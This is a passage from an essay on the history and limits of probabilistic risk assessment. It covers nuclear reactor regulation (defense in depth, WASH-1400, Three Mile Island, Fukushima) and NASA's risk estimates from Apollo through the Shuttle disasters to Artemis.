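### Defense in depth and the single-failure rule

By this time regulators described their approach as defense in depth, meaning several successive barriers so that a single failure does not cause a disaster. In 1967 Beck told Congress that there were three: good design and construction to prevent accidents from starting, safety systems to stop small mishaps from growing, and further systems to confine whatever radioactivity escaped. The term has never had an official definition, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999). It can mean these broad stages or only the physical barriers, such as the metal tubes around the fuel, the coolant system and the containment.

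The agency's draft design criteria of 1967 relied more heavily on the safety systems. An earlier draft had required the containment to survive even a complete failure of emergency cooling, but the new one required only a "substantial margin". In return, the agency extended the single-failure rule to electric power and to the systems that cool the core and the containment. Under this rule, a safety system must still work if any one component fails, so a plant that needs one pump must have at least two.

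Compliance with the rule is easy to check, but it doesn't show how reliable a system is. If each of two pumps fails on one demand in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail on one demand in 10,000. If their shared power supply also fails on one demand in 1,000 and stops them both, the pair fails about eleven times as often, although there are still two pumps. Specialists call this a common-cause failure. It had already happened at a reactor in West Germany, where a single manufacturing defect disabled the relays that were supposed to shut the reactor down.

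### The emergency cooling dispute

Safety now depended on emergency cooling to prevent a meltdown, which the containment might not survive. Over the winter of 1970–71, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model of a reactor, with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. They let the coolant escape through a break and pumped in emergency water. Steam pressure kept the water away from the core, and about 90 percent of it ran straight out through the break.

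The model differed from a real reactor in its size, its proportions and the paths the water took, so the result did not prove that a full-size system would fail. But nobody had tested a full-size system. The claim that one would work rested on computer calculations, and the experiment gave people a reason to doubt them. The agency at first kept the results quiet, hoping that further research would reverse them. In June 1971 it issued interim rules for emergency cooling.

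Public hearings on those rules began in January 1972 and continued into 1973. The Union of Concerned Scientists, then a new group, led much of the questioning. Some government experts testified that they had doubts about the calculations. Opponents accused the agency of silencing a staff witness who disagreed with it.

The final rules, issued in December 1973, were somewhat stricter. They lowered the maximum allowed temperature of the metal around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. Above such temperatures the metal reacts quickly with steam and becomes brittle, and it may shatter when cold water reaches it. The rules also specified the pessimistic assumptions companies had to use in their calculations, such as that the fuel gave off 20 percent more heat after shutdown than the standard figures indicated. The first reactor at Indian Point closed in 1974 because its emergency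 cooling did not meet the requirements. The hearings also damaged the agency's reputation, and in 1975 Congress abolished it and gave its safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

### How much did caution cover?

Defenders of the worst-case method say that its pessimism made up for much of what engineers did not know. A building strong enough to hold the steam from a break in the largest pipe can also hold the steam from a break in a smaller one, whatever the cause. The emergency cooling rules, for example, required calculations that predicted higher temperatures than later experiments found, including some with a small nuclear reactor. In 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to accept more realistic calculations. At Fermi 1, the barriers contained an accident that nobody had foreseen.

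This argument works better for milder versions of the imagined accident than for accidents that develop differently. During the debate over large reactors, General Electric argued that the agency's list of accidents left out small mishaps that could grow into serious ones. The single-failure rule made this gap worse, because designers who had shown that a plant could survive one failure did not have to consider two minor faults coinciding with an operator's mistake. In 1979 a stuck valve and operators' errors caused about half of the core at Three Mile Island to melt, although the containment held.

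The method also missed some routes past the containment. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards gives the example of a break where the high-pressure coolant system meets other piping. If that piping is too weak for the pressure and runs outside the containment, coolant can escape without passing through the building. Engineers had reviewed the barriers separately and did not recognize the importance of this accident until they began calculating probabilities for the whole plant.

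The committee still thought that extra barriers were the right response where knowledge was poor. A regulator can ask what happens if a barrier fails without knowing how likely that is. Estimates of how often a fire would damage critical cables, for instance, were largely guesswork, so the committee favoured strict rules to prevent fires. But it also complained that officials had used defense in depth to resist changes that seemed sensible, and that the approach had sometimes imposed needless costs. Without probabilities, it was hard to say whether a third pump or a thicker wall would improve safety more, or when a plant had enough protection.

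## Evidence from calculated probabilities: risk assessment for nuclear reactors

An engineer deciding whether a third pump is worth its price needs to know how often the first two will fail together and what else could damage the core. Analysts can work this out with probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which combines the probabilities of smaller failures to estimate how often accidents will happen and how bad they will be.

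### A worked example

The analysis starts with an initiating event, which disrupts the plant's normal operation. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2017) uses the example of a broken pipe that lets cooling water escape from the reactor. An event tree traces what could happen next, with one branch at each safety system for success and another for failure. In Lochbaum's tree, to prevent core damage, the reactor has to shut down, at least one of two emergency pumps has to replace the lost water, and the plant then has to keep removing heat.

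A fault tree works backward from a failure to its possible causes. Suppose that two pumps supply water to a reactor core, and that each fails if its motor doesn't start (1 time in 100), its valve sticks (1 in 200) or its control switch is faulty (1 in 200). Any one of these faults is enough, so the analyst adds the probabilities and gets about 1 in 50 for each pump. The core loses its water supply only if both pumps fail. If they fail independently, the analyst multiplies their probabilities and gets 1/50 × 1/50 = 1/2,500.

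Suppose also that the pipe breaks once in 100 years of operation and that heat removal fails 1 time in 10,000. (All these figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.) The two kinds of accident then have these frequencies:

- Both pumps fail: 1/100 × 1/2,500 = 4 in a million per year.
- Heat removal fails: 1/100 × 1/10,000 = 1 in a million per year.

The total probability of core damage is 5 in a million per year, or one damaged core per 200,000 years of operation. A third identical pump would make the first kind of accident very rare and cut the total by 78 percent, so it looks like a good purchase.

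But suppose the same technician services all the pumps, and 1 time in 500 makes a mistake that keeps them all from starting. This common-cause failure raises the chance of losing both pumps from 1 in 2,500 to 6 in 2,500. The total rises to 25 in a million per year, or one damaged core in 40,000 years, five times as often as before. The third pump now cuts the total by only 16 percent, because the technician's mistake disables it too. Having someone else check the work would probably help more and cost less.

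In a full study, analysts repeat this for every initiating event they can think of and add up the results to get the plant's core damage frequency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies mostly on studies that stop there, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006). Analysts can also estimate how often the containment would fail and how much harm the public would suffer.

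### Early attempts

Engineers had long wanted such numbers. In 1953 a statistician at General Electric, which ran the Hanford plutonium reactors in Washington state, proposed calculating the chance of a disaster from the chain of small malfunctions that would lead to it. The company gave up after eight months. It had trouble imagining all the ways a reactor could fail, and *WASH-1400* (Bartel 2016) explains that the company's statisticians did not know the reactors and its engineers did not know statistics.

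In the mid-1960s the Atomic Energy Commission wanted probabilities to set beside the alarming death toll in its unpublished update of WASH-740. According to Wellock, one contractor could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. A second estimate ranged from once in 100 million years to once in 10 million billion years. The agency's staff considered the figures useless.

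Much of the difficulty in calculating these probabilities came from common causes, where a single fault disables several components at once. In a dispute that began in 1969, General Electric estimated that the probability of a reactor failing to shut down when needed was less than one in 400 trillion. E. P. Epler, a consultant who allowed for common causes, estimated that shutdown systems failed about once in every 1,000 times they were called on.

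### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see the unpublished update. The agency refused but promised him a new study. It planned to spend about $200,000 and use a few staff, who were too busy with licence applications to make progress. Pressure from Congress, the courts and the new Environmental Protection Agency then turned the study into a much larger project. In March 1972 the agency's technical adviser Stephen Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to plan it. Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

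Some of the agency's leaders hoped the study would "bury" WASH-740. Commissioner James Ramey was wary of estimating deaths. Rasmussen won him over in May 1973 with a rough estimate that the chance of a core melt with serious health effects was one in a million, although the team had done little of the detailed work by then.

Nearly 60 people worked on the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), which examined two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. Its main innovation was to combine fault trees, which Bell Labs had developed in 1962 for the American missile programme, with event trees in a single analysis of a whole plant.

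The August 1974 draft of the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) estimated one core melt in 17,000 reactor-years. The final report of October 1975 put it at one in 20,000, or about one every 200 years in a country with 100 reactors. Wellock writes that the result surprised even Norman Rasmussen, who directed the study, because experts had long talked of a meltdown as a one-in-a-million event. The study found that most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures rather than the large pipe break that regulators had chosen as their main design-basis accident. It also found that most core melts would do much less harm than people feared.

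The executive summary of the Reactor Safety Study compared the risk from reactors with the risks from air crashes, earthquakes and hurricanes. It estimated that an accident killing 1,000 or more people would happen at one of 100 reactors once in a million years. Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, had already told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. The reactor figures came from a new method that nobody had checked against a meltdown at a plant of the kind it described, whereas poker odds can be calculated exactly and insurers have long records of air crashes.

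### The Lewis review

Representative Morris Udall complained in 1977 that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, and the NRC appointed seven experts to review it under the physicist Harold Lewis. In their September 1978 report, the reviewers said the study had made reactor safety a more rational subject, and they recommended wider use of its methods. They could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that the uncertainty was much larger than stated. The data were sparse, and the study team had no good way to quantify common-cause failures. The reviewers also objected to optimistic assumptions about evacuation and to the treatment of fires, earthquakes and human error. They judged that the executive summary did not fairly represent the main report.

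In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and told its staff not to use the study's figures uncritically. It still said the study contained important insights, but newspapers reported that the agency had disowned it. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later.

### Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island

A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had already exposed one of the weaknesses that the Lewis group criticized. On 22 March 1975, between the draft and final versions of Rasmussen's report, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to material around electrical cables. The fire burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, including 628 that were important to safety. Operators lost many of their instruments and had to improvise repairs to shut the plant down safely. A single fire can disable both a safety system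 and its backups if their cables run through the same room. Rasmussen's team added an estimate of the risk from such fires to an appendix.

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped. A maintenance error prevented the backup pumps from delivering any water. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and stuck. The control panel indicated that the valve had closed, so the operators did not realize the reactor was losing coolant, and they turned off pumps that the core needed.

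The accident supported two of the study's main findings. A small leak led to a melted core, as the study had warned. A large break lets the pressure drop enough for low-pressure pumps to flood the core, but a small leak can leave the pressure too high for them. The study had also predicted that the plant would contain most such accidents, and very little radioactivity escaped.

Sources disagree about how much more the study predicted. Garrick (2014) writes in *PRA-based risk management* that the study had identified the accident. Bartel writes more cautiously that it included the general pattern, but examined a different reactor design and did not include operators switching off the pumps after misreading their instruments. Bartel's account is fairer, because a plant manager could not have used the study to prevent that mistake.

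The Three Mile Island accident did not confirm the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. American power reactors had run for at most about 500 reactor-years, so at that rate the chance of a melt by then was about 2.5 percent. Two official inquiries still recommended more risk assessment of this kind. One of them, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, pointed out that the study had singled out such accidents four years earlier and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had been slow to use its methods.

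### From a study to a rule

Plant owners soon found uses for PRA. After the Union of Concerned Scientists petitioned the NRC to close two reactors at Indian Point, near New York City, the owners commissioned risk studies of that plant and of Zion, near Chicago. Garrick, who directed both studies, reports that they persuaded the hearing board to let the plants run without expensive additions such as a filtered vent for the containment. The studies also identified several cheap changes that would reduce the risk.

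In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals. Under these goals, a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1 percent to a neighbour's existing risk of sudden accidental death, and the plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of dying of cancer. These additions are too small to observe directly, so checking whether a plant meets the goals requires calculating them.

In 1988 the NRC asked the owners of every plant to search for its weak points, and encouraged but did not require them to use PRA. In 1990 the NRC's new study of five plants estimated the chance of a core melt at between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 per plant per year. In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC called for more use of PRA "in all regulatory matters", as far as the methods and data allowed, but as an addition to defense in depth and the older worst-case rules. Garrick complained in 2014 that no regulation yet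 required existing plants to have a PRA, although all of them had one of some sort. New plants licensed under the more recent Part 52 rules did need one.

In March 2026, more than a year before its deadline, the NRC finished a third set of rules, Part 53, for advanced reactors (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). Companies can use it or the older Parts 50 and 52. The law firm K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that PRA mostly supplements fixed requirements under the older rules but is central under Part 53. Applicants propose their own measures of risk and use the analysis to decide which equipment matters most for safety and how to plan for emergencies. The analysis should cover outside hazards, several reactors affecting one another, and unfamiliar fuels and coolants. Safety decisions will therefore depend most on PRA for new designs, which have the least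 operating data.

An October 2026 rule may help with that, because it lets companies use test results from government demonstration reactors. They must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). In November the NRC announced that its independent safety committee would concentrate on new kinds of reactor and other significant safety questions, to speed up licensing. In July it had also proposed a broader, 553-page revision of its licensing rules, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

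### Predicted and observed meltdowns

The sociologist John Downer cites historical estimates of one serious meltdown in about 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years. The most pessimistic figure in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1990 study was one in 10,000 reactor-years, so the historical estimates are roughly three to eight times as high.

The meltdown rate depends on what counts as a meltdown. *Physicist Reviews Nuclear Meltdowns* (Fuller, 2011) reproduces a New York Times article that gives one of the highest rates, one core-damage accident every 1,309 reactor-years. That is eleven accidents in the 14,400 reactor-years the world's reactors had run by 2011, including those at Fermi 1 and a test reactor near Los Angeles. Other ways of counting accidents over the same reactor-years give much lower rates.

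| Accidents counted | Number | Reactor-years per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 4,800 |
| Chernobyl and each of the three melted reactors at Fukushima | 4 | 3,600 |
| The same four and Three Mile Island | 5 | 2,900 |
| The longer list, with small and experimental reactors | 11 | 1,300 |

A meltdown rate must be calculated from the accidents and operating years of the same reactors. IMechE, Britain's professional body for mechanical engineers, calculated a rate of one meltdown in 4,600 reactor-years. It counted the fire at Windscale, a military reactor, but used only the operating years of civil power reactors. Nuclear Monitor reports about 20 melted cores when military reactors are included, but a rate based on that count would need to include the military reactors' operating years too.

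Fukushima makes the largest difference. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake struck the plant, on Japan's east coast, and its emergency power came on as intended. A tsunami then knocked out that power, and three cores melted. The *Reactor Safety Study* had already listed a total loss of power as an important route to a meltdown, but the plant's owners had badly underestimated how large a wave could reach the site. The wave also struck several reactors at once, which an analysis of one reactor at a time would miss.

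If the true rate were one accident in 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more accidents in 14,400 reactor-years would be about 18 percent, so three accidents would not be strong evidence against the prediction. The chance of five or more would be less than 2 percent. But these calculations treat the accidents as independent, and the three at Fukushima had a single cause.

Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, concluded with very high confidence that the accident record rules out the industry's predictions. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) also found more core damage than predicted, and *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that such comparisons have almost always found probabilistic risk assessment too optimistic. Defenders reply that American risk studies never covered Chernobyl, a Soviet design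 with no Western-style containment, and that reactors have improved since. According to a summary from the University of Sussex, accidents have become much less frequent, but there is still a better than even chance of another on the scale of Three Mile Island every 10 to 20 years.

The American record alone cannot settle the argument. American reactors had run for almost 4,000 reactor-years by the end of 2025, according to Balch's *NRC Proposes Key Changes to Reactor Licensing Regulations* (2026). If Fermi 1 is left out as experimental, Three Mile Island is the only meltdown at a commercial plant in that time. That result is plausible under two very different meltdown rates: the chance of at least one meltdown would be about 33 percent at a rate of one in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the chance of no more than one would be about 41 percent at one in 2,000. The worldwide evidence that past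 calculated totals were too low is fairly strong, but it is of little use for judging a particular modern plant.

### Ranking weaknesses

Many supporters of PRA care less about the total than about which failures contribute most to it. A study that overstates the reliability of every valve and pump to a similar degree may still rank the failures correctly, even though its total is wrong. The history gives this view some support. The *Reactor Safety Study* directed attention to small leaks before Three Mile Island, and the studies of Zion and Indian Point found inexpensive improvements. In 1984 the NRC thought that estimates of core melts caused by earthquakes, fires and floods could be 10 to 30 times too high or too low, yet the following year it credited PRA with finding weaknesses that owners could fix cheaply.

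But rankings can also be wrong. In the worked example, a single common cause turned the third pump from an excellent purchase into a poor one, and a hazard that nobody thought of does not appear on the list. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) identifies another weakness, the analysts' assumption that initiating events occur independently of the condition of the safety systems. A plant with careless maintenance may well have more broken pipes and more broken pumps at the same time.

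Analysts' estimates for the same event can also differ widely. The NRC and the industry separately assessed 52 serious incidents from 1969 to 1979, and the industry's figure for the Browns Ferry fire was less than 1 percent of the NRC's. Lochbaum, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, later compared industry and NRC estimates for ten safety violations from after 2000. The industry's estimates averaged about 13 percent of the NRC's. He chose violations that the NRC had rated as serious, which favours cases where the NRC's estimate was high, but the industry's figure was lower in all ten and never more than half the NRC's. A company whose penalty depends on the result has a reason to prefer the lower number, so a regulator needs its own analysts.

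## Risk estimates rejected and restored: NASA from Apollo to the Shuttle

NASA built its own spacecraft and also decided whether they were safe to fly, so no outside regulator could ask for a risk estimate or make its own. Early in the Apollo programme, the agency estimated its chances of failure, disliked the results and stopped making such estimates. It resumed only after it lost the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986.

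### Three estimates for Apollo

Joseph Shea, who led systems engineering for Apollo at NASA headquarters, had to compare ways of reaching the Moon. Shea (1998), in *Oral History Transcript*, recalled that his team divided each plan into about a hundred steps, such as starting or stopping an engine, gave each step a probability of success and multiplied them all. The first results were about a 30 percent chance of a successful mission and slightly less than one chance in 100 of losing the crew. His targets were 90 percent and one in 1,000. Shea thought even the 30 percent was optimistic, but he mainly wanted to know which plan was better, and for that it was enough to use the same probability for any step that appeared in both plans.

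Jones (2019), in *Program Promotion Can Distort Space Systems Engineering and Deny Risk*, repeats two better-known and more pessimistic figures. One is that a full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) put the chance of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back at "less than 5 percent". Jones does not give the failure rates the analysts assumed. The story probably goes back to *The Space Shuttle*, an engineering magazine article by Bell and Esch (1989). NASA told it without a number in its 2002 guide to PRA, beginning with "Legend has it".

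A member of the planning team that Shea chaired recalled the other figure, a calculation that 30 astronauts would die before three came back. It assumed that every part of the mission would work at least as well as anything had before, and that rockets would fail half as often as the most reliable ones at the time. With three astronauts to a crew, that means ten crews lost for each one that returned, or a survival chance of about 9 percent. Shea remembered the same team putting it above 99 percent. The "less than 5 percent" figure measures something other than survival, because a crew can fail to land and still come home alive, as Apollo 13's did. All three numbers reached print through recollection or retelling, so none of them is very reliable.

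Such calculations are also very sensitive to their assumptions. If each of 100 steps works 98.8 percent of the time, the whole mission succeeds about 30 percent of the time. At 97 percent per step, it succeeds less than 5 percent. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, explain that the Apollo analysts used deliberately cautious failure rates where they should have used average ones, and multiplying those rates together compounded the caution.

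Apollo crews landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts. If the chance of success had been 30 percent per attempt, the probability of at least six landings would have been only about 0.4 percent. But engineers had improved the spacecraft since the estimates were made. In January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts during a launch-pad rehearsal in a cabin filled with pure oxygen. The astronaut Frank Borman, who served on the review board, said that "none of us gave any serious consideration" to a fire, although fires in pure oxygen had already killed people elsewhere. NASA then changed the cabin atmosphere, looked more closely at what could burn and encouraged anyone to challenge a design.

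NASA's inspector general puts the risk of losing an Apollo crew at one in ten per mission, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk*. At that rate, the chance that all nine crews that flew to the Moon would return was about 39 percent.

### What replaced the numbers

Jones reports that NASA's administrator thought publishing the "less than 5 percent" result could do "irreparable harm", and that the agency cancelled the work. Shea also gave a technical reason for distrusting reliability figures. Nicholas Golovin, who chaired a government committee on large rockets, wanted to be 95 percent sure that the Saturn V would work nine times out of ten before it carried a crew. That would take about 29 launches without a failure, since 0.9^29 ≈ 0.05 (Shea remembered the number as 48). At one launch every three months, the tests would have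 lasted more than seven years. NASA planned about ten test launches, then cut that to two. Shea concluded that the agency had to rely on engineering confidence and "a little wishing and lucking and hoping".

He was right that NASA could not prove a reliability figure with test flights, but this was a poor reason not to estimate one. As Paté-Cornell and Dillon point out, PRA is most useful when a whole system has flown too rarely to establish its reliability, because engineers often know much more about its parts.

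NASA turned to failure modes and effects analysis, described in the National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988). Engineers listed the ways each piece of hardware could fail and worked out the worst result. If that was the loss of the crew or the vehicle, they classed the item as Criticality 1, or 1R if it had a backup. These items went on a critical items list. NASA's policy was not to fly with them, so managers had to approve a waiver for each one, based on a written argument for keeping it. The list had 2,369 items before Challenger and 4,686 after NASA reviewed it.

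Such a list helps engineers find weak points, but it doesn't rank the 2,369 items by risk. A single part that almost never fails may be less dangerous than several backups that tend to fail together. In a worked example on solid rocket motors, the National Academies found that the riskiest item had a backup.

NASA based the waivers on engineering judgment. The head of reliability and safety for Apollo had decided that "statistics don't count for anything" and that careful design was what reduced risk. Apollo's success seemed to prove him right, and NASA designed the Shuttle without a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of the whole vehicle.

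### Estimates for the Shuttle

NASA still needed risk estimates, because it planned to launch the Galileo probe, which carried plutonium, to Jupiter from a Shuttle. A contractor looked up the record of solid-fuel rockets like the Shuttle's two boosters and found that about one in 40 had failed. Jones reports that the NASA official sponsoring the study made an "engineering judgment" and assumed a failure rate of one in 1,000 or even one in 10,000. Analysts working for the Air Force objected that this had "no quantitative justification at all" and put the rate at around one in 100. In 1985 NASA's Johnson Space Center, which managed the Shuttle programme, assigned booster failure a probability of one in 100,000.

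The physicist Richard Feynman found the same spread when he served on the presidential commission that investigated Challenger. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly one in 100, while managers put it at one in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

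The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid rockets, or about one in 25. Feynman acknowledged that this included the early flights of new designs, and thought a failure rate of one in 50 was fairer for mature rockets. Special care might bring it below one in 100, he thought, but probably not to one in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people. They wrote that because the Shuttle did, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

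By January 1986 the Shuttle had made 24 flights without losing a crew. The table gives the chance of such a run under each estimate, treating the contractor and Air Force figures as rates per flight.

| Estimate | Failure rate per flight | Chance of 24 flights without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| All past solid rockets, two per flight | About 1 in 13 | 14% |
| Mature solid rockets, two per flight | About 1 in 25 | 38% |
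| Contractor's historical data | 1 in 40 | 54% |
| Air Force analysts and NASA's working engineers | 1 in 100 | 79% |
| NASA sponsor's assumptions | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 98% to 99.8% |
| Johnson Space Center and NASA's managers | 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |

The Shuttle's first 24 flights, all successful, were evidence against very high risks. If the risk had been one loss in eight flights, for instance, the chance of 24 successes would have been only 4 percent. But the flights did little to show whether the engineers' estimate of one in 100 or the managers' estimate of one in 100,000 was right. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should have ended up only 56 percent confident in the managers' figure. The loss of the 25th flight was far more informative, because the chance of losing a Shuttle within 25 flights was 22 percent by the engineers' estimate and one in 4,000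 by the managers'.

### The O-rings

Some of the 24 flights had come back with damage, so NASA could learn more without waiting for a crash. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's segments against the burning gas inside. On several flights, hot gas had eroded a ring or blown past it. The designers had not expected the rings to erode at all.

When officials were deciding whether Challenger could fly, they considered an earlier flight on which hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when it was cut one full radius deep, so they claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under the load it was built for. The bridge still stands, but it has no safety factor because the beam should not have cracked at all. NASA's formula for predicting erosion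 was a curve fitted to data, and some of the measurements were twice as high as the curve.

The night before Challenger's launch was much colder than for any earlier Shuttle flight. Engineers warned against launching, but cold was not a formally recognized reason for delay. Each booster joint had a second ring in case the first failed, but the weather could affect both. Tests later reported by the U.S. House of Representatives confirmed that any rainwater in the joint would have frozen and that the ice could have pushed the second ring out of position. On 28 January 1986 a joint in the right-hand booster leaked, and flame reached the large fuel tank beside it. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died.

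The sociologist Diane Vaughan called what happened to the O-rings the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a known warning sign as normal because no disaster has followed it. Each flight that survived some erosion became a reason to accept it on the next. In Vaughan's account, which Jones summarizes, difficult goals and limited money had turned Apollo's safety culture into a "culture of production", where people put efficiency and following the rules ahead of solving problems. Poor communication also kept warnings from having an effect. By this explanation, the disaster could have happened without anyone knowingly risking the crew's lives.

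Feynman found the same habit in the Shuttle's main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, so this finding is harder to attribute to hindsight. NASA had originally approved an engine for a given running time only if two others had run twice as long without failing. Then cracks appeared in turbine blades, in one case after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA made 1,375 seconds the new limit, although the last inspection to find no cracks had been at 1,100 seconds and the crack could have formed at any time in between. It also stopped counting cracks as failures, and since no blade had broken, no engine had failed under the new definition.

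### Probabilities return

The National Research Council's 1988 review praised much of NASA's safety work, but noted that the agency defined risk as the "chance" of loss without ever formally estimating that chance. The review's chapter *Risk Assessment and Risk Management* said that officials often had relevant test data and calculations, but turned them into subjective judgments that outsiders could not check or compare. It asked for quantitative measures of risk.

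NASA was slow to adopt probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Some managers thought the money for a PRA would be better spent on strengthening the Shuttle, which assumed that they already knew where to strengthen it. Two trial studies suggested that they did not. The studies found accident sequences that NASA's earlier analyses had missed, and parts below the top criticality level contributed up to 30 percent of the risk. An extra power unit could make the Shuttle more dangerous, because its fuel might leak and burn. According to GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1996), NASA still relied mainly on qualitative methods ten years after Challenger, and attributed this to cost, missing data and a lack of expertise.

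The new totals were close to what the engineers had told Feynman. A study for the Galileo launch gave a median estimate of one lost Shuttle in 78 flights. The first PRA of an entire mission, in 1995, gave a range of one in 76 to one in 230, although it left out some causes of accidents, including most damage from tiny meteoroids.

Another study from the early 1990s looked at the black tiles that shielded the Shuttle's underside from the heat of re-entry. The tiles accounted for about a tenth of the total risk, and 15 percent of them accounted for 85 percent of that share, so inspectors knew where to look first. Only two tiles had failed in flight, one after debris hit it, probably insulation from the fuel tank. Different NASA centres managed the tank and the tiles. In 2001 Paté-Cornell and Dillon cited the link between the two systems as an example of what analysts would miss if they studied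 each one separately.

On 1 February 2003 Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam insulation had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the front edge of the left wing, which let in hot gas. The tile study had identified the source of the danger but not the part that failed. According to a NASA history (2006), Boeing engineers predicted damage from foam with a computer model whose limits they did not understand. The board that investigated the accident criticized NASA for "reliance on past success as a substitute for sound engineering practices", as Feynman had over the O-rings.

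NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, or one in about 68 flights. Near the end of the programme, the safety office at Johnson Space Center used its probabilistic risk assessment and 30 years of experience to estimate how dangerous the early flights had been. According to a news report reposted by collectSPACE, the office put the chance of a catastrophe at one in nine on each of the first nine flights and one in ten on each of the next 16. At those odds, NASA had only about a 7 percent chance of completing its first 24 flights safely, as it did, so either the early crews were lucky or the estimate is somewhat too high. According to *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), the risk changed in steps rather than falling steadily with experience, and it sometimes rose, for example when NASA gave up safety margin for better performance.

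### Was dropping risk analysis the ultimate cause?

Harry Jones, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, thinks most explanations of the two Shuttle accidents start too late. *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* (Jones, 2019) calls the Apollo-era decision to abandon risk analysis the "ultimate cause" of both. Jones argues that designers without risk estimates placed a fragile crew vehicle beside the fuel tank instead of above it and left out any way to escape during launch. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* (Jones, 2021) adds the use of solid boosters to these design choices. By the time anyone investigated, the design was largely fixed, and investigators could only recommend better management.

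He is persuasive about the design. Challenger's crew cabin fell for two minutes and 45 seconds before hitting the ocean, so an escape system might have saved some of the crew. Foam falling from a tank cannot hit a capsule above it. The newer Orion spacecraft has gone back to Apollo's arrangement, with a launch escape system.

It is much less clear that a risk calculation would have changed the Shuttle's design. NASA was trying to sell the programme to a reluctant Congress with promises of up to 60 flights a year, and escape equipment would have reduced the payload. The Galileo study also counts against Jones's argument, because the contractor's analysis found a worrying failure rate and the sponsor replaced it. The result of a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) in 1972 could easily have been replaced too. By the time NASA lost Columbia, it had been using PRA for years, and its managers had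 risk estimates near one in 100.

Vaughan and the Columbia board better explain why NASA disregarded warnings it already had, but they explain less well why one leaking seal or one piece of foam could kill everyone on board. Still, the board did not overlook the design as completely as Jones suggests, since its list of causes included "the original compromises that were required to gain approval for the Shuttle". Dropping risk analysis probably made those compromises easier to accept, but the evidence does not support calling it the ultimate cause of both accidents.

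### Crew-loss estimates for Artemis

While it is still developing a spacecraft, NASA now sets a limit on the estimated chance of losing a crew. Spaceflight Now reported in March 2026 that the limit for the first two landings of Artemis, NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon, is about one in 40 for operations at the Moon and one in 30 for the whole trip. NASA is therefore openly prepared to accept about twice the risk that Shuttle crews actually faced. If each mission only just meets the limit for the whole trip, the chance of losing at least one of the two crews is about 7 percent.

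The agency still uses older rules alongside the number, including one that no single failure should cause a catastrophe. SpaceX's lander has trouble meeting that rule because an elevator is the astronauts' only way back to the cabin, about 115 feet above the ground. The programme tracks the elevator as a top risk and is working with the company on another way in. NASA's inspector general also found gaps in the planned tests and in the analysis of how long a crew could survive after an accident that did not kill them at once. NASA would have no means of rescuing them. The agency plans to land the vehicle without a crew before it carries astronauts to the surface.

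In April 2026 four astronauts flew around the Moon on Artemis II and came home safely. Their rocket and capsule had flown together only once before, without a complete life support system, according to The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* (2026). The safe return is weak evidence that the risk was low, because even at a risk of one in 30 a crew would return safely 97 percent of the time. Engineers could learn more from the capsule itself. The Shuttle's O-rings had not performed as expected, but in October NASA (2026) reported, after further analysis, that the Artemis II heat shield had.

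## Evidence from physical tests: the Comet and early jet airliners

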